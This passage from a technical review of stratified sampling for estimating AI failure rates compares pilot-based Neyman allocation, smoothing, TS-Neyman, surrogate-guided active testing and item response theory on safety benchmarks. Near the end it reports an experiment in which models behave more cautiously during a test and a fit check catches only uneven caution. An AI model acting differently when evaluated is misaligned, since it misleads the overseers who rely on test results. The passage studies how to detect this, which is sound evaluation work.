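Those ratios refer to the pseudo-risk, which overstates the actual error here, as it did for GAFS-WL. An estimate of 0 for the ordinary prompts is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points. The sensitive stratum contributes more error, because its prompts fail 2% of the time and its pilot has a 67% chance of containing no failures. In about two-thirds of runs, neither pilot contains a failure, all 1,940 remaining calls go to the adversarial stratum, and the evaluator reports a failure rate of about 0.30% instead of 0.57%. Averaged over all possible pilots, the mean squared error is about 4.9 times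 the oracle's and nearly twice that of simple random sampling. A bigger budget mostly makes the estimate of the adversarial rate more precise, so at 20,000 calls the mean squared error is about 49 times the oracle's.

A pilot that does contain a failure overestimates the standard deviation for ordinary prompts instead. One failure in 20 calls gives an estimate of 0.22, about seven times the true value of 0.032. A pilot of this size cannot produce an estimate between 0 and 0.22, so it cannot estimate this stratum's standard deviation accurately.

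Economists have studied the same rule in experiments where researchers use a pilot to choose the sizes of the treatment and control groups. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, kept the pilot size fixed while the main experiment grew without limit. They found that the rule can then give an estimate with higher variance than an equal split would. This happens when outcomes vary about equally in the two groups, so that an unequal split has little to gain, or when outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance.

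Rare failures are heavy-tailed in this sense. Kurtosis, the usual measure, is 3 for a normal distribution and 1/[p(1−p)] − 3 for a pass/fail outcome with failure probability p, which is 998 when p is 0.001. With 20 observations, the standard error of an estimated variance is about a third of the true variance for normal outcomes and about seven times the true variance for pass/fail outcomes with p = 0.001.

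*When and How to Pilot* (2026) calls this weakness "boundary vulnerability" and attributes the loss to relying on a small variance estimate, since the loss occurs even when no group has a large variance. The rule still approaches the Neyman allocation as the pilot grows. The paper also considers a trimmed version that limits how uneven the split can become.

The two-step procedure in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, has the same problem. Each stratum is a single benchmark question, and the procedure estimates its standard deviation from a few rewordings of the question, with no correction for small samples. For large benchmarks, *Position* recommends at least three samples per question to estimate the variance. Suppose the model fails a question 10% of the time and the pilot has three queries. All three pass with probability 0.73, in which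 case the question gets no further queries and its estimated failure rate is zero. Even if the estimate is exactly right whenever at least one pilot query fails, the average estimate for such a question is about 2.7%. Averaging over a thousand similar questions does not remove the bias, because the estimate for each one is too low on average.

Small pilots are hard to avoid when the budget per task is small. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) works with 8 to 64 outputs per task and notes that, at that scale, small pilots provide little information about any one task.

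### Adding half a failure

The human-auditing procedure in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* avoids a zero estimate by adding half a success and half a failure to each pilot. If x of the m pilot outcomes are failures, the smoothed rate is

p̃ = (x + 1/2)/(m + 1),

and the estimated standard deviation is √(p̃(1−p̃)).

In the three-stratum example, the most likely result of a pilot with 20 calls per stratum is no ordinary failures, no sensitive failures and six adversarial ones. The smoothed standard deviations are then 0.152, 0.152 and 0.462. The rule splits the remaining calls 88%, 9% and 3%, whereas proportional allocation would split them 90%, 9% and 1%. Including the pilot, the three strata get about 1,731, 191 and 78 calls. The variance is 1.5 times the oracle's, compared with 2.3 times for proportional allocation.

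Smoothing pulls the split towards proportional allocation because it gives strata with little evidence similar estimated standard deviations. If no pilot shows any failure, these estimates are all equal and the remaining calls follow the weights exactly. The evaluator then gains nothing from the pilot but doesn't lose much.

The paper tested several allocations on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on which the model's accuracy was 80.54%. It grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated human checks by revealing the answer key for a sample. With 200 labels, the root mean squared error over 5,000 simulated audits was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with an oracle allocation based on the true standard deviation of every stratum. Simple random sampling would have an error of about 2.8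 points. Equal allocation did badly because the model gave similar confidence to most of its answers, so most strata were small, and the labels used on them would have reduced the error more in the large strata.

Given these results, a two-stage rule can improve very little on proportional allocation. Even perfect knowledge of the standard deviations would reduce mean squared error by only 4%. A pilot of ten labels from each of four strata would use 40 of the 200 labels, which outweighs that gain.

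Much of the information in those labels is then lost, because the paper's estimator keeps the pilot separate from the second-stage sample. Pooling them would bias the estimate, since the pilot's results influence how many more labels each stratum gets. For a stratum of N outputs, the estimator adds the pilot's m known results to an estimate for the other N − m, based on the second-stage sample alone. When N is in the thousands, ten known results hardly affect the total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the remaining 160 labels. Its variance is about a quarter higher than if all 200 had contributed.

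### Drawing a plausible variance

Morikawa and colleagues designed TS-Neyman to update its variance estimates after every call. It builds on the oracle's rule, which makes each call in the stratum where the marginal gain, w_k²σ_k²/[n_k(n_k+1)], is largest. A plug-in version of this rule, plug-in greedy, uses the current sample variance in place of σ_k², so a stratum with no observed failures has an estimated gain of zero and never gets another call.

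TS-Neyman replaces σ_k² with a random draw from the values that the evidence still allows. This is Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between two treatments. A Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over an unknown quantity given the data, supplies the draws. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Make at least two pilot calls in every stratum.
2. Draw a variance σ̃_k² for each stratum from its posterior.
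3. Compute w_k²σ̃_k²/[n_k(n_k+1)] for each stratum.
4. Make the next call in the stratum with the largest result, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The posterior comes from treating outcomes as normally distributed. Pass/fail outcomes are not, but Morikawa and colleagues use the normal model only to generate draws, and their proofs do not assume it. Each draw is

σ̃_k² = [ν₀s₀² + (n_k − 1)s_k²]/X,

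where s_k² is the sample variance in stratum k and X is a random number from a chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n_k − 1 degrees of freedom. The user chooses s₀², a prior guess at the variance, and ν₀, which is roughly the number of observations that the guess is worth.

Early draws vary widely. With ν₀ = 2, the middle 90% of draws span a factor of 22 after two pilot calls and 2.8 after 20 calls. A stratum with few calls therefore occasionally gets a large draw, which brings it another call. MC-UCB instead adds a deterministic margin that shrinks as the stratum gets more calls.

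When failures are rare, the prior matters more than the randomness. Each failure adds about 1 to the numerator. With ν₀ = 2 and s₀² = 0.25, one of the combinations the paper tests, the prior adds 0.5. It therefore acts as half a failure, like the pseudo-count, but TS-Neyman combines it with new evidence after every call.

In the three-stratum example, the pilot again has no failures among the ordinary or sensitive prompts and six among the adversarial ones. With a typical draw for each stratum, the marginal gains are about 0.000047 for ordinary prompts, 0.00000047 for sensitive ones and 0.00000006 for adversarial ones. TS-Neyman therefore keeps sampling ordinary prompts until there have been about 95 of them, when their marginal gain falls to roughly that of the sensitive prompts.

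There is about a one-in-three chance that no ordinary prompt fails in the whole run. Even then, the ordinary stratum ends with about 1,055 calls, compared with 1,247 under the oracle, if the other strata fail at their usual rates and the draws stay near the middle of their distributions. The pseudo-risk in this case is only 4% higher than the oracle's.

Morikawa and colleagues suggest setting s₀² to the pooled variance of the pilots, so that the prior suits the scale of the outcomes. This would be risky when failures are rare. If every pilot call passes, s₀² is zero, and so is every draw. The algorithm then picks strata at random until one produces a failure, and sends all later calls to that stratum. A small positive minimum for s₀² would prevent this.

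### What happens as the budget grows

The paper proves that TS-Neyman's share of calls in each stratum converges to the Neyman share. The theorem assumes a fixed number of strata, independent outcomes within each stratum and variances above zero.

The proof first shows that the number of calls in every stratum grows without limit. If calls in one stratum stopped, its draws would keep the same spread, while the marginal gains elsewhere would shrink towards zero as calls accumulated there, so that stratum would eventually get another call. Each stratum's draws therefore settle on its true variance. From then on, the stratum with the largest gain has less than its Neyman share, and the next call reduces the shortfall. The last step shows that a weighted sum of squared gaps between the actual and Neyman shares goes to zero.

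The ratio of TS-Neyman's pseudo-risk to the oracle's converges to 1. The estimate also satisfies a central limit theorem: for large n, it is approximately normal around the true rate with variance (Σ w_kσ_k)²/n. This is the variance under the oracle's allocation, so having to learn the σ_k adds no variance in the limit. An evaluator can use the normal approximation to build a confidence interval.

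Neither result gives a rate, so neither shows how large n must be. MC-UCB, by contrast, has a bound for every budget, though a very loose one. At 2,000 calls, the normal approximation can fail badly in the three-stratum example. If no ordinary prompt has failed, the ordinary stratum contributes nothing to the estimated standard error. The estimate is then about half of what it should be, and the confidence interval is too narrow.

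### Experiments

Morikawa and colleagues tested the algorithm on two artificial populations and one real dataset, with budgets from 100 to 2,000. Both artificial populations have five strata, containing 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the items. In the bounded-loss test, outcomes are numerical losses with standard deviations rising from 0.08 in the largest stratum to 0.32 in the smallest. In the binary test, the outcome is whether a model makes an error, and the error rates are 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%.

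The real data are online comments from the CivilComments dataset. The researchers trained a text classifier and divided the test comments into five equal groups by its confidence. The classifier was wrong on 31.2% of the comments in the least confident group and on 2.1% in the most confident.

Besides the two plug-in rules and equal allocation, they included H-CLIP-OGD, which adapts an earlier design for experiments to several strata. Dai, Gradu and Harshaw (2023) developed the original design in *Clip-OGD* for trials in which participants arrive one at a time and each receives one of two treatments. It adjusts the probability of each treatment after every participant, and its variance approaches that of the best fixed design in large samples. H-CLIP-OGD keeps a probability for each stratum and moves the probabilities in the direction that would most reduce the estimated variance. It also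 gives every stratum a small minimum probability, which shrinks over time. The large-sample guarantee that Dai and colleagues proved does not apply to H-CLIP-OGD.

The table gives the range of relative efficiency across the six budgets. Relative efficiency is a method's mean squared error divided by that of an oracle that knows every stratum's standard deviation and uses Neyman allocation.

| Method | Bounded loss | Binary errors | CivilComments |
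|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Neyman | 1.012–1.031 | 0.988–1.141 | 0.900–1.076 |
| H-CLIP-OGD | 1.119–1.447 | 1.170–1.322 | 0.967–1.114 |
| Equal allocation | 1.358–1.422 | 1.358–1.488 | 1.011–1.212 |
| Two-stage plug-in | 2.234–3.896 | 3.788–37.933 | 1.316–15.731 |
| Plug-in greedy | 1.688–2.368 | 4.659–78.837 | 1.790–33.604 |

The plug-in rules did much worse on pass/fail outcomes than on numerical losses. At 2,000 calls, a relative efficiency of 78.8 on the binary test would mean that the estimate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points, when the true error rate is only 5.15%.

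On CivilComments, plug-in greedy's relative efficiency rose almost in proportion to the budget, from 1.79 at 100 labels to 33.6 at 2,000. The oracle's mean squared error falls as 1/n, so twenty times as many labels reduced plug-in greedy's by only about 6%. The two-stage rule improved up to about 400 labels and then levelled off. At 2,000 labels, plug-in greedy put an average of 1,506 in the least confident group, compared with 703 for the oracle and 695 for TS-Neyman.

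A slightly larger pilot fixes the problem when outcomes are numerical. In a separate test with normally distributed outcomes, plug-in greedy's relative efficiency was 1.68 with two pilot calls per stratum and 1.00 with five. With uniformly distributed outcomes, it improved from 2.96 to 1.02. TS-Neyman's advantage almost disappeared with five pilot calls in both cases. Pass/fail outcomes often have a sample variance of exactly zero, which almost never happens with numerical outcomes. In the largest stratum of the binary test, where the error rate is 2%, five pilot calls show no error 90% of the time.

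### The missing comparison with proportional allocation

The paper does not test proportional allocation, the usual choice when the variances are unknown, but the published stratum sizes and rates are enough to calculate its performance. On the binary test, Σ w_kσ_k² is 0.0462 and (Σ w_kσ_k)² is 0.0405, so proportional allocation has a relative efficiency of 1.14.

| Method that learns nothing | Bounded loss | Binary errors |
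|---|---|---|
| Proportional allocation | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| Equal allocation | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| Simple random sampling | 1.68 | 1.21 |

The calculated values for equal allocation fall within the ranges that the simulations produced, which suggests that the formula describes these tests well.

On the binary test, proportional allocation was a much stronger competitor than any of the published ones. It easily beat equal allocation, and H-CLIP-OGD did no better than 1.17 at any budget. Equal allocation did worse than simple random sampling because it used a fifth of its calls on a stratum that holds 1% of the items. TS-Neyman's worst result, 1.141, was level with proportional allocation, so it gained nothing from learning the variances at that budget. On the bounded-loss test, TS-Neyman did clearly better than proportional allocation at every budget, with at most 1.03 against 1.18.

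The CivilComments groups are equal in size, so equal allocation there is the same as proportional allocation, apart from rounding. TS-Neyman's mean squared error was 7% to 14% lower than equal allocation's at each of the six budgets. Averaged over the budgets, relative efficiency was 1.01 for TS-Neyman, 1.05 for H-CLIP-OGD and 1.13 for equal allocation. The difference between TS-Neyman and H-CLIP-OGD is too small to rank them.

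Some of these values are below 1, which would mean that a method beat the oracle, but the likely reason is simulation noise. When errors are roughly normal, a mean squared error from R independent runs has a relative standard error of about √(2/R), and the ratio of two such errors has about √(4/R). For the ratio, that is 4.5% in the artificial tests, which used 2,000 runs, and 9% in CivilComments, which used 500. TS-Neyman's 0.900 is only about one standard error below 1. The same noise explains the results for twelve different priors, which ranged from 0.943 to 1.040 with no clear pattern. It is not enough to explain the 1.141, which is about three standard errors above 1.

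Most of TS-Neyman's apparent advantage on binary outcomes, then, comes from the weakness of the two plug-in rules it was compared with, neither of which uses smoothing. According to the variance formula, the two-stage rule with a pilot of ten calls per stratum and half a failure added would average about 1.09 on the binary test, if the budget is large enough that the pilot's calls hardly matter. The unsmoothed rule reached 37.9. At a budget of 100, however, such a pilot would use half the calls, so a method that learns from every call could help more.

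### A posterior for pass/fail outcomes

Pass/fail outcomes have a simple posterior, so an evaluator does not need the normal model. The usual prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. With a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, x failures in m calls give a Beta(x + 1/2, m − x + 1/2) posterior. Its mean is (x + 1/2)/(m + 1), which is the pseudo-count formula again. To allocate calls, an evaluator could draw a rate p from the posterior and use p(1−p) as the variance.

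Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, also used Beta posteriors to choose which prompt to run next, but for a different purpose: to estimate how many prompts in a fixed benchmark elicit some behaviour with more than a given probability. For example, they ran GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and estimated how many it refuses more than 95% of the time. When the model always generated its most likely next token, it refused 98 of the 100. After 50 randomly sampled outputs per prompt, the most probable number with a refusal rate above 95% was 94.

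Their sequential method picks the prompt whose next output should most reduce the uncertainty about this count. They compared two versions of it against round-robin sampling, which runs every prompt in turn. The greedy version uses the mean of each posterior, and the Thompson version uses a random draw from it.

On 80 prompts where a judge model compared answers from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both versions reduced uncertainty faster than round-robin, and greedy was slightly ahead. On the harmful requests, neither had a clear advantage because the model refused nearly all of them almost every time. Most prompts therefore needed many outputs to confirm a refusal rate above 95%, and choosing among them helped little. In a simulation where the true rates were known and half the prompts had a refusal rate of only 75%, greedy also settled on the right count faster than Thompson sampling.

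These results suggest why greedy allocation failed so badly in the tests of TS-Neyman. Longjohn and colleagues' greedy rule also makes no random draws, but its prior keeps a few identical outcomes from counting as certainty. Plug-in greedy probably failed because of the estimate of zero, which smoothing removes without any randomness. The evidence is indirect, because counting prompts above a threshold is a different task from estimating an average failure rate.

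### Limits and minimum quotas

Morikawa and colleagues warn that very small pilots, heavy tails and a badly wrong model of the outcomes can still distort TS-Neyman's early allocations. Batches and delayed results can also distort them, since the theory assumes that each outcome is available before the next call. This constrains evaluators who run thousands of calls in parallel or wait days for human judgements. The tests cover only two artificial populations and one dataset, and none involves a language model's outputs.

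They also point out that minimising the error of an average can leave few calls for small groups that matter for safety or fairness. They recommend setting a minimum quota for each stratum, reporting the number of calls in each, and choosing in advance which groups to report separately.

In the binary test, the smallest stratum holds 1% of the items and has the highest error rate, 35%. Neyman allocation gives it 47 of 2,000 calls, so its estimated error rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A quota of 200 calls for this stratum would reduce that to about 3 points but raise the variance of the overall estimate by about 6%.

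## Using a cheaper model to guess the variances

A pilot uses part of the budget to find out where outcomes vary. An evaluator can instead guess this by running a cheaper model, the surrogate, on every prompt before calling the target, the model under evaluation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* proposes such a method for tests where the target's answers are expensive to check. Its budget counts labels, which are expert verdicts on whether an answer is right, and the method assumes that the surrogate's answers are cheap.

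### From ten answers to an allocation

The method uses semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy, −Σ p log p, is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Semantic entropy merges the first two because they mean the same thing, which leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33.

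The method has four steps:

1. The surrogate answers every prompt in the pool ten times. The evaluator computes the semantic entropy of the ten answers and their self-consistency, which is the share that agree with the most common answer.
2. Prompts with zero entropy form one stratum. The evaluator sorts the rest by entropy and cuts them into four strata of equal size.
3. Stratum h, with N_h prompts and a mean self-consistency of p_h, gets labels in proportion to N_h(√(p_h(1−p_h)) + 0.75), with a minimum of one.
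4. The evaluator draws prompts at random within each stratum, runs the target on them, has the answers labelled, and weights the results by stratum size.

If the surrogate answers a question with B seven times, C twice and D once, the entropy is 0.80 and the self-consistency is 0.7.

The third step uses the surrogate's rate of agreement with itself as a guess at the target's accuracy. The guess is rough, because the surrogate can give the same wrong answer ten times and different questions may be hard for the target. A bad guess doesn't bias the estimate, because the strata and the number of labels in each are fixed before labeling begins.

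### Importance weights and how they failed

The method replaces an earlier approach to active testing, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Active Testing* (2021). Their approach has no strata. At each step it gives every remaining prompt i its own probability q_i of selection, which is higher where a surrogate expects the target to do badly. This oversamples failures, so each outcome needs a weight to correct for it. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N prompts, the weight is

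v_m = 1 + (N−M)/(N−m) × [1/((N−m+1)q_i) − 1].

The average of the weighted outcomes is the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. When M is small compared with N, the weight is close to 1/(Nq_i), so a prompt with half the usual chance of selection counts about twice as much.

If q_i were proportional to the loss on each prompt, every weighted outcome would equal the true average, and a single label would be enough. Nobody knows the losses in advance, so Kossen and colleagues use the surrogate's expected loss. For a pass/fail outcome with an estimated failure probability p_i, it would be better to make q_i proportional to √p_i, because this minimizes the variance, which depends on Σ p_i/q_i. This is close to Neyman's rule, because σ is about √p when failures are rare.

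The weights can distort the estimate when the surrogate is confident but wrong. A prompt sampled with a twentieth of the usual probability has a weight of about 20, so with 100 labels, one unexpected failure there raises the estimated failure rate by 20 percentage points. Kossen and colleagues keep the weights bounded by setting a minimum probability for every prompt. They also advise against using the target as its own surrogate, because the surrogate's predictions would then always match the target's. In their test of this approach with an image classifier on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the approach did worse than uniform random sampling.

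Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, applied LURE to language models that classify text. Their surrogate was a model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never retrained it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion one. Across four datasets, active testing typically reduced the error by 32% compared with uniform sampling. It failed when the 70-billion model was both surrogate and target on a set of movie reviews. The wrong label was attached to 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest target loss, and removing the high-loss reviews solved the problem.

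With generated text, LURE did no better than uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks in the approximate Neyman paper. The first version chose questions by the entropy of the surrogate's individual tokens. The paper attributes this version's failure partly to paraphrasing, which raises the entropy without changing the meaning, and partly to overconfidence, which squeezes most of the values into a narrow range. A second version used semantic entropy and also failed, so the paper attributes the problem to the weights. When the surrogate is confident on questions where the target is not, few of those questions are selected, and those few get large weights and dominate the estimate.

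These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Berrada and colleagues report the median squared error over repeated runs, while the approximate Neyman paper reports the mean. If a few runs draw an outcome with a very large weight, the mean rises but the median barely changes. Berrada and colleagues also estimated a logarithmic loss, which can be very high for a confident mistake, so their method had more variation to exploit than it would with pass/fail outcomes.

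It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the strata, because the offset of 0.75 limits how unequal the weights can be, and a similar floor on the selection probabilities would do the same in LURE. The approaches can be combined. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) keeps the importance weights, adds cheap predictions for the whole pool, and can run separately inside each stratum.

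### Label savings and their price

The approximate Neyman paper uses four benchmarks with known answers. Three are text-only exams, and the fourth, MMBench, has questions about images. The paper simulates the whole labelling process 3,000 times for each budget and measures the mean squared error. The savings below are relative to uniform sampling at the same error. The last column is ten times the size of the pool.

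| Benchmark | Surrogate → target | Labels, uniform | Labels, method | Saving | Surrogate answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen-3.5 4B → 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% | 30,000 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen-3.5 2B → 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% | 120,320 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano → GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% | 1,980 |
| MMBench | Qwen-3-VL 2B → 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% | 43,290 |

On MMLU-Pro, the evaluator generates 120,320 surrogate answers to save 74 labels. If computing costs grow in proportion to model size, generating those answers costs about five times as much as running the target once on every question in the pool. The method therefore makes sense when human experts mark the answers. With a cheap automatic judge, an evaluator could run the target on every question instead.

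### How closely the method tracks the oracle

The paper describes its method as closely tracking an oracle that uses the same five strata but knows the target's true standard deviation in each. The most detailed evidence comes from MMLU-Redux, with a 2-billion-parameter surrogate and a 9-billion-parameter target. The table gives each rule's mean squared error as a percentage of uniform sampling's. The square-root rule allocates labels in proportion to √N_h, without using any information about the variances.

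| Labels | Proportional | Square root of size | Surrogate method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.6 | 89.3 | 85.7 | 84.3 |
| 100 | 91.9 | 85.4 | 80.7 | 85.7 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 84.9 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| 400 | 92.3 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 81.2 |
| 800 | 93.4 | 85.6 | 82.5 | 80.7 |
| Average | 91.4 | 86.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |

The oracle removes only about 17% of the error, so there was little gain to track. About half of that gain comes from stratification itself, since proportional allocation already removes 8.6%.

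At 100 labels the method beats the oracle by five points, which can only be simulation noise, as in the TS-Neyman tests. With 3,000 trials, each mean squared error has a relative standard error of about √(2/3,000), or 2.6%. That is about 2 points on a value of 83, so the difference between two rules has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference averaged over the five budgets has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

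The method's lead of 7.7 points over proportional allocation is therefore real. Its gap of 0.9 points to the oracle could be anything from zero to about 3.5. Its lead of 2.6 points over the square-root rule is just under two standard errors, so it is not quite certain that using the surrogate to guess the variances helps, beyond using it to form the strata. The number of strata and the offset were also chosen using this benchmark and this pair of models, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

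### An offset larger than the signal

The surrogate has little effect on how the formula allocates labels. The formula adds 0.75 to √(p_h(1−p_h)), which is always between 0 and 0.5, so the result is between 0.75 and 1.25. Apart from rounding and the minimum of one label, no stratum can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another.

In practice the range is even narrower. Where all ten answers agree, p_h is 1 and the value is 0.75. In the other four strata, every question has at least one answer out of ten that differs from the rest, so p_h is at most 0.9 and the value is between 1.05 and 1.25. The rule therefore amounts to sampling the unanimous questions at 60% to 71% of the rate of the others.

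Even this simple rule can come close to the oracle. Suppose the surrogate gives unanimous answers to half the questions and has a self-consistency of 0.72 on the rest, while the target answers 95% of the unanimous questions and 72% of the others correctly. The variance is then 90% of that under uniform sampling with proportional allocation, 82% with the surrogate rule and 81% with the oracle. These figures are invented, but they resemble the averages in the table. The oracle would sample the unanimous questions at about half the rate of the others, and a small error in that ratio barely increases the variance.

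Without the offset, the rule would have the same problem as a pilot with no failures, and would give the unanimous stratum only the minimum of one label. In the invented example, with 100 labels, the variance would then be about nine times that of uniform sampling. The paper tested offsets from 0.5 to 5. Offsets between 0.5 and 1 gave almost the same error, while an offset of 5 raised the average error from 83.7% to 87.6%.

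An offset of 0.75 is far too large when failures are rare. In the three-stratum example with ordinary, sensitive and adversarial prompts, the oracle samples adversarial prompts at 14.5 times the rate of ordinary ones. Even with perfect surrogate estimates of all three standard deviations, the offset would limit this ratio to about 1.5. The variance would be 1.9 times the oracle's, and the rule would achieve only a third of the oracle's advantage over proportional allocation.

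### When the guesses are too confident

Liu and colleagues tested a similar rule without an offset, using an automatic judge's scores for the outputs under evaluation instead of a surrogate's answers. For pass/fail verdicts, they estimated each stratum's standard deviation as √(s̄(1−s̄)), where s̄ is the stratum's mean score. They compared the resulting allocation with proportional allocation on the same ten strata, using 250 human labels for each of 19 question-answering systems.

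The rule lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems. Across all 19, the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the best case, the five lowest-scoring strata contained no variation, so the rule moved labels from them to strata where outcomes differed. In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum were close to 1, but people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported by their evidence. The rule cut that stratum's share from 25 labels to five. An offset of 0.75 would have left it with at least 15 labels.

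Liu and colleagues also changed the judge's probabilities artificially. Pushing them towards the extremes raised the error in 26 of 27 configurations, and pulling them towards the middle lowered it in 20 of the 27. This supports using some offset, though its best size depends on how reliable the scores are.

They also compared allocations based on the scores alone with allocations learned from a pilot of 50 labels. When every rule averaged all the labels within each stratum, the scores alone gave a lower error for all 19 systems. Averaging the two allocations lowered the error further for 17 systems, with a median reduction of 7%. But the usual 95% confidence intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, because the pilot's outcomes had influenced the later sampling. On human preference data, the averaged allocation beat the scores alone in only one of eight configurations.

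### From exam answers to harmful outputs

The approximate Neyman paper uses only questions whose answers a program can check, so that marking errors don't obscure sampling errors. It leaves open-ended generation to future work.

When the failures are harmful outputs, semantic entropy could rank prompts in the wrong order. If a surrogate writes ten harmless stories for one request, each may have a different meaning, which gives the highest possible entropy. If it refuses a request for dangerous instructions ten times, the entropy is zero. The method would then sample the story request at a higher rate, even though the target is more likely to fail on the dangerous one. An evaluator could instead judge the surrogate's outputs and use the surrogate's failure rate on each prompt, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

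### Borrowing from 192 other models

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, makes much heavier use of other models' results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models. The paper reports that about ten well-chosen prompts can replace several of the individual benchmarks, which cuts the number of prompts by 97% to 99%.

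Their model gives each language model an ability θ on each benchmark, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability of a safe response is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ−b))).

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty responds safely half the time. The item's discrimination sets how quickly the probability of a safe response changes as ability rises. The researchers estimated every item's difficulty and discrimination from the other models' responses, which took up to a million responses in total.

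An adaptive test then chooses the item with the largest Fisher information, a²P(1−P), at the current estimate of θ. After each response, it updates the estimate and chooses again. For a model with θ = 0, the information is 1 for an item with a = 2 and b = 0. It is about 0.01 for an item with a = 2 and b = −3, on which this model responds safely 99.8% of the time. The factor P(1−P) is the variance of a pass/fail outcome, as in Neyman's rule, but here the aim is to estimate θ, the model's position on a scale. A regression fitted on other models then converts θ into a predicted score for the full benchmark.

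The headline reduction is relative to running every item, so ten random items would achieve it too. It is fairer to compare the errors of adaptive and random subsets of the same size. On three of the benchmarks, the error was 18% to 34% lower with ten adaptive items than with ten random ones. If the error of a random subset is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, matching that accuracy would take 15 to 23 random items, so adaptive sampling would need 33% to 56% fewer items. With 25 items, the advantage in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random subsets did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

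The errors are also large relative to rare failure rates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items each, which had typical errors of 4 to 7 percentage points, while the failure rate in the three-stratum example is only 0.57%.

### What the ability model takes for granted

A stratified estimate needs accurate weights and random sampling within strata. The item response model needs several further assumptions:

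- A single number, θ, captures everything that the model's other responses on a benchmark could reveal about its response to the next item.
- Each item has the same difficulty and discrimination for the new model as for the models used to estimate them.
- The probability of a safe response rises with ability along the logistic curve.

Suppose a new model fails on 5% of the items, all of which nearly every earlier model handled safely. These items provide little information at most ability levels, so an adaptive test is unlikely to choose them and could give the model an excellent score. A random sample of 100 items would include about five of the failures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed items on which all their models behaved alike, since those items can't distinguish between the models, but a new model might be the first to fail on one of them.

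They tested their method on models left out of the fitting, chosen at random from the same collection, which is easier than evaluating a new model stronger than all the others. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of predicting full scores from a few items, on 19 benchmarks. All of them relied on the new model being similar to earlier ones. They became much less accurate for stronger models, and few then beat a simple average over a random sample.

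The extra assumptions do have one benefit, which is that an evaluator can check whether a model's responses fit them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extra cautious during a test. When the models were cautious only on some items, their responses looked improbable, and the check caught at least 80% of these cases at a false alarm rate of 10%. It caught far fewer of the models that were equally cautious on every item, because they looked like ordinary models with higher ability. An evaluator using a stratified estimate has no comparable check and would simply report the lower failure rate.

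*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of adaptive test to six safety benchmarks. It measured how well a short test reproduced the full benchmark's *ranking* of ten models. On every benchmark where a short test could reach a rank correlation above 0.90, it saved at least 80% of the items. The largest saving was 99.9%, on AIR-Bench 2024, where about six of the 5,694 items were enough. A correct ranking doesn't provide failure rates, however. Better estimates of the rates also don't guarantee a better ranking. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the score-based allocation that helped 13 of the 19 systems identified the best system in 97.2% of runs, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation.

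An evaluator can also use other models' results without assuming the ability model is correct. They can group items into strata by estimated difficulty, sample randomly within each stratum, and weight each stratum's result by its number of items. If the new model has an unusual weakness, the strata will be less useful and the variance higher, but the estimate will still be unbiased.

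## Harmful outputs too rare to appear in a pilot

An evaluator who has sorted prompts into strata still has to learn how often the model fails in each one, which is hardest when failures are very rare. For a small failure rate p, the standard deviation is roughly √p, or about 0.1 at 1 in 100 and 0.001 at 1 in a million, so Neyman's rule gives the 1-in-100 stratum 100 times as many calls per unit of weight. A pilot of 100 calls is too small to estimate this ratio. It has no failures 99.99% of the time at a rate of 1 in a million, 99% of the time at 1 in 10,000, and still 37% of the time at 1 in 100.

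When n calls produce no failures, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. A model with failure rate p passes n times in a row with probability (1−p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 passes, the 95% upper limit is about 3%. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million passes.

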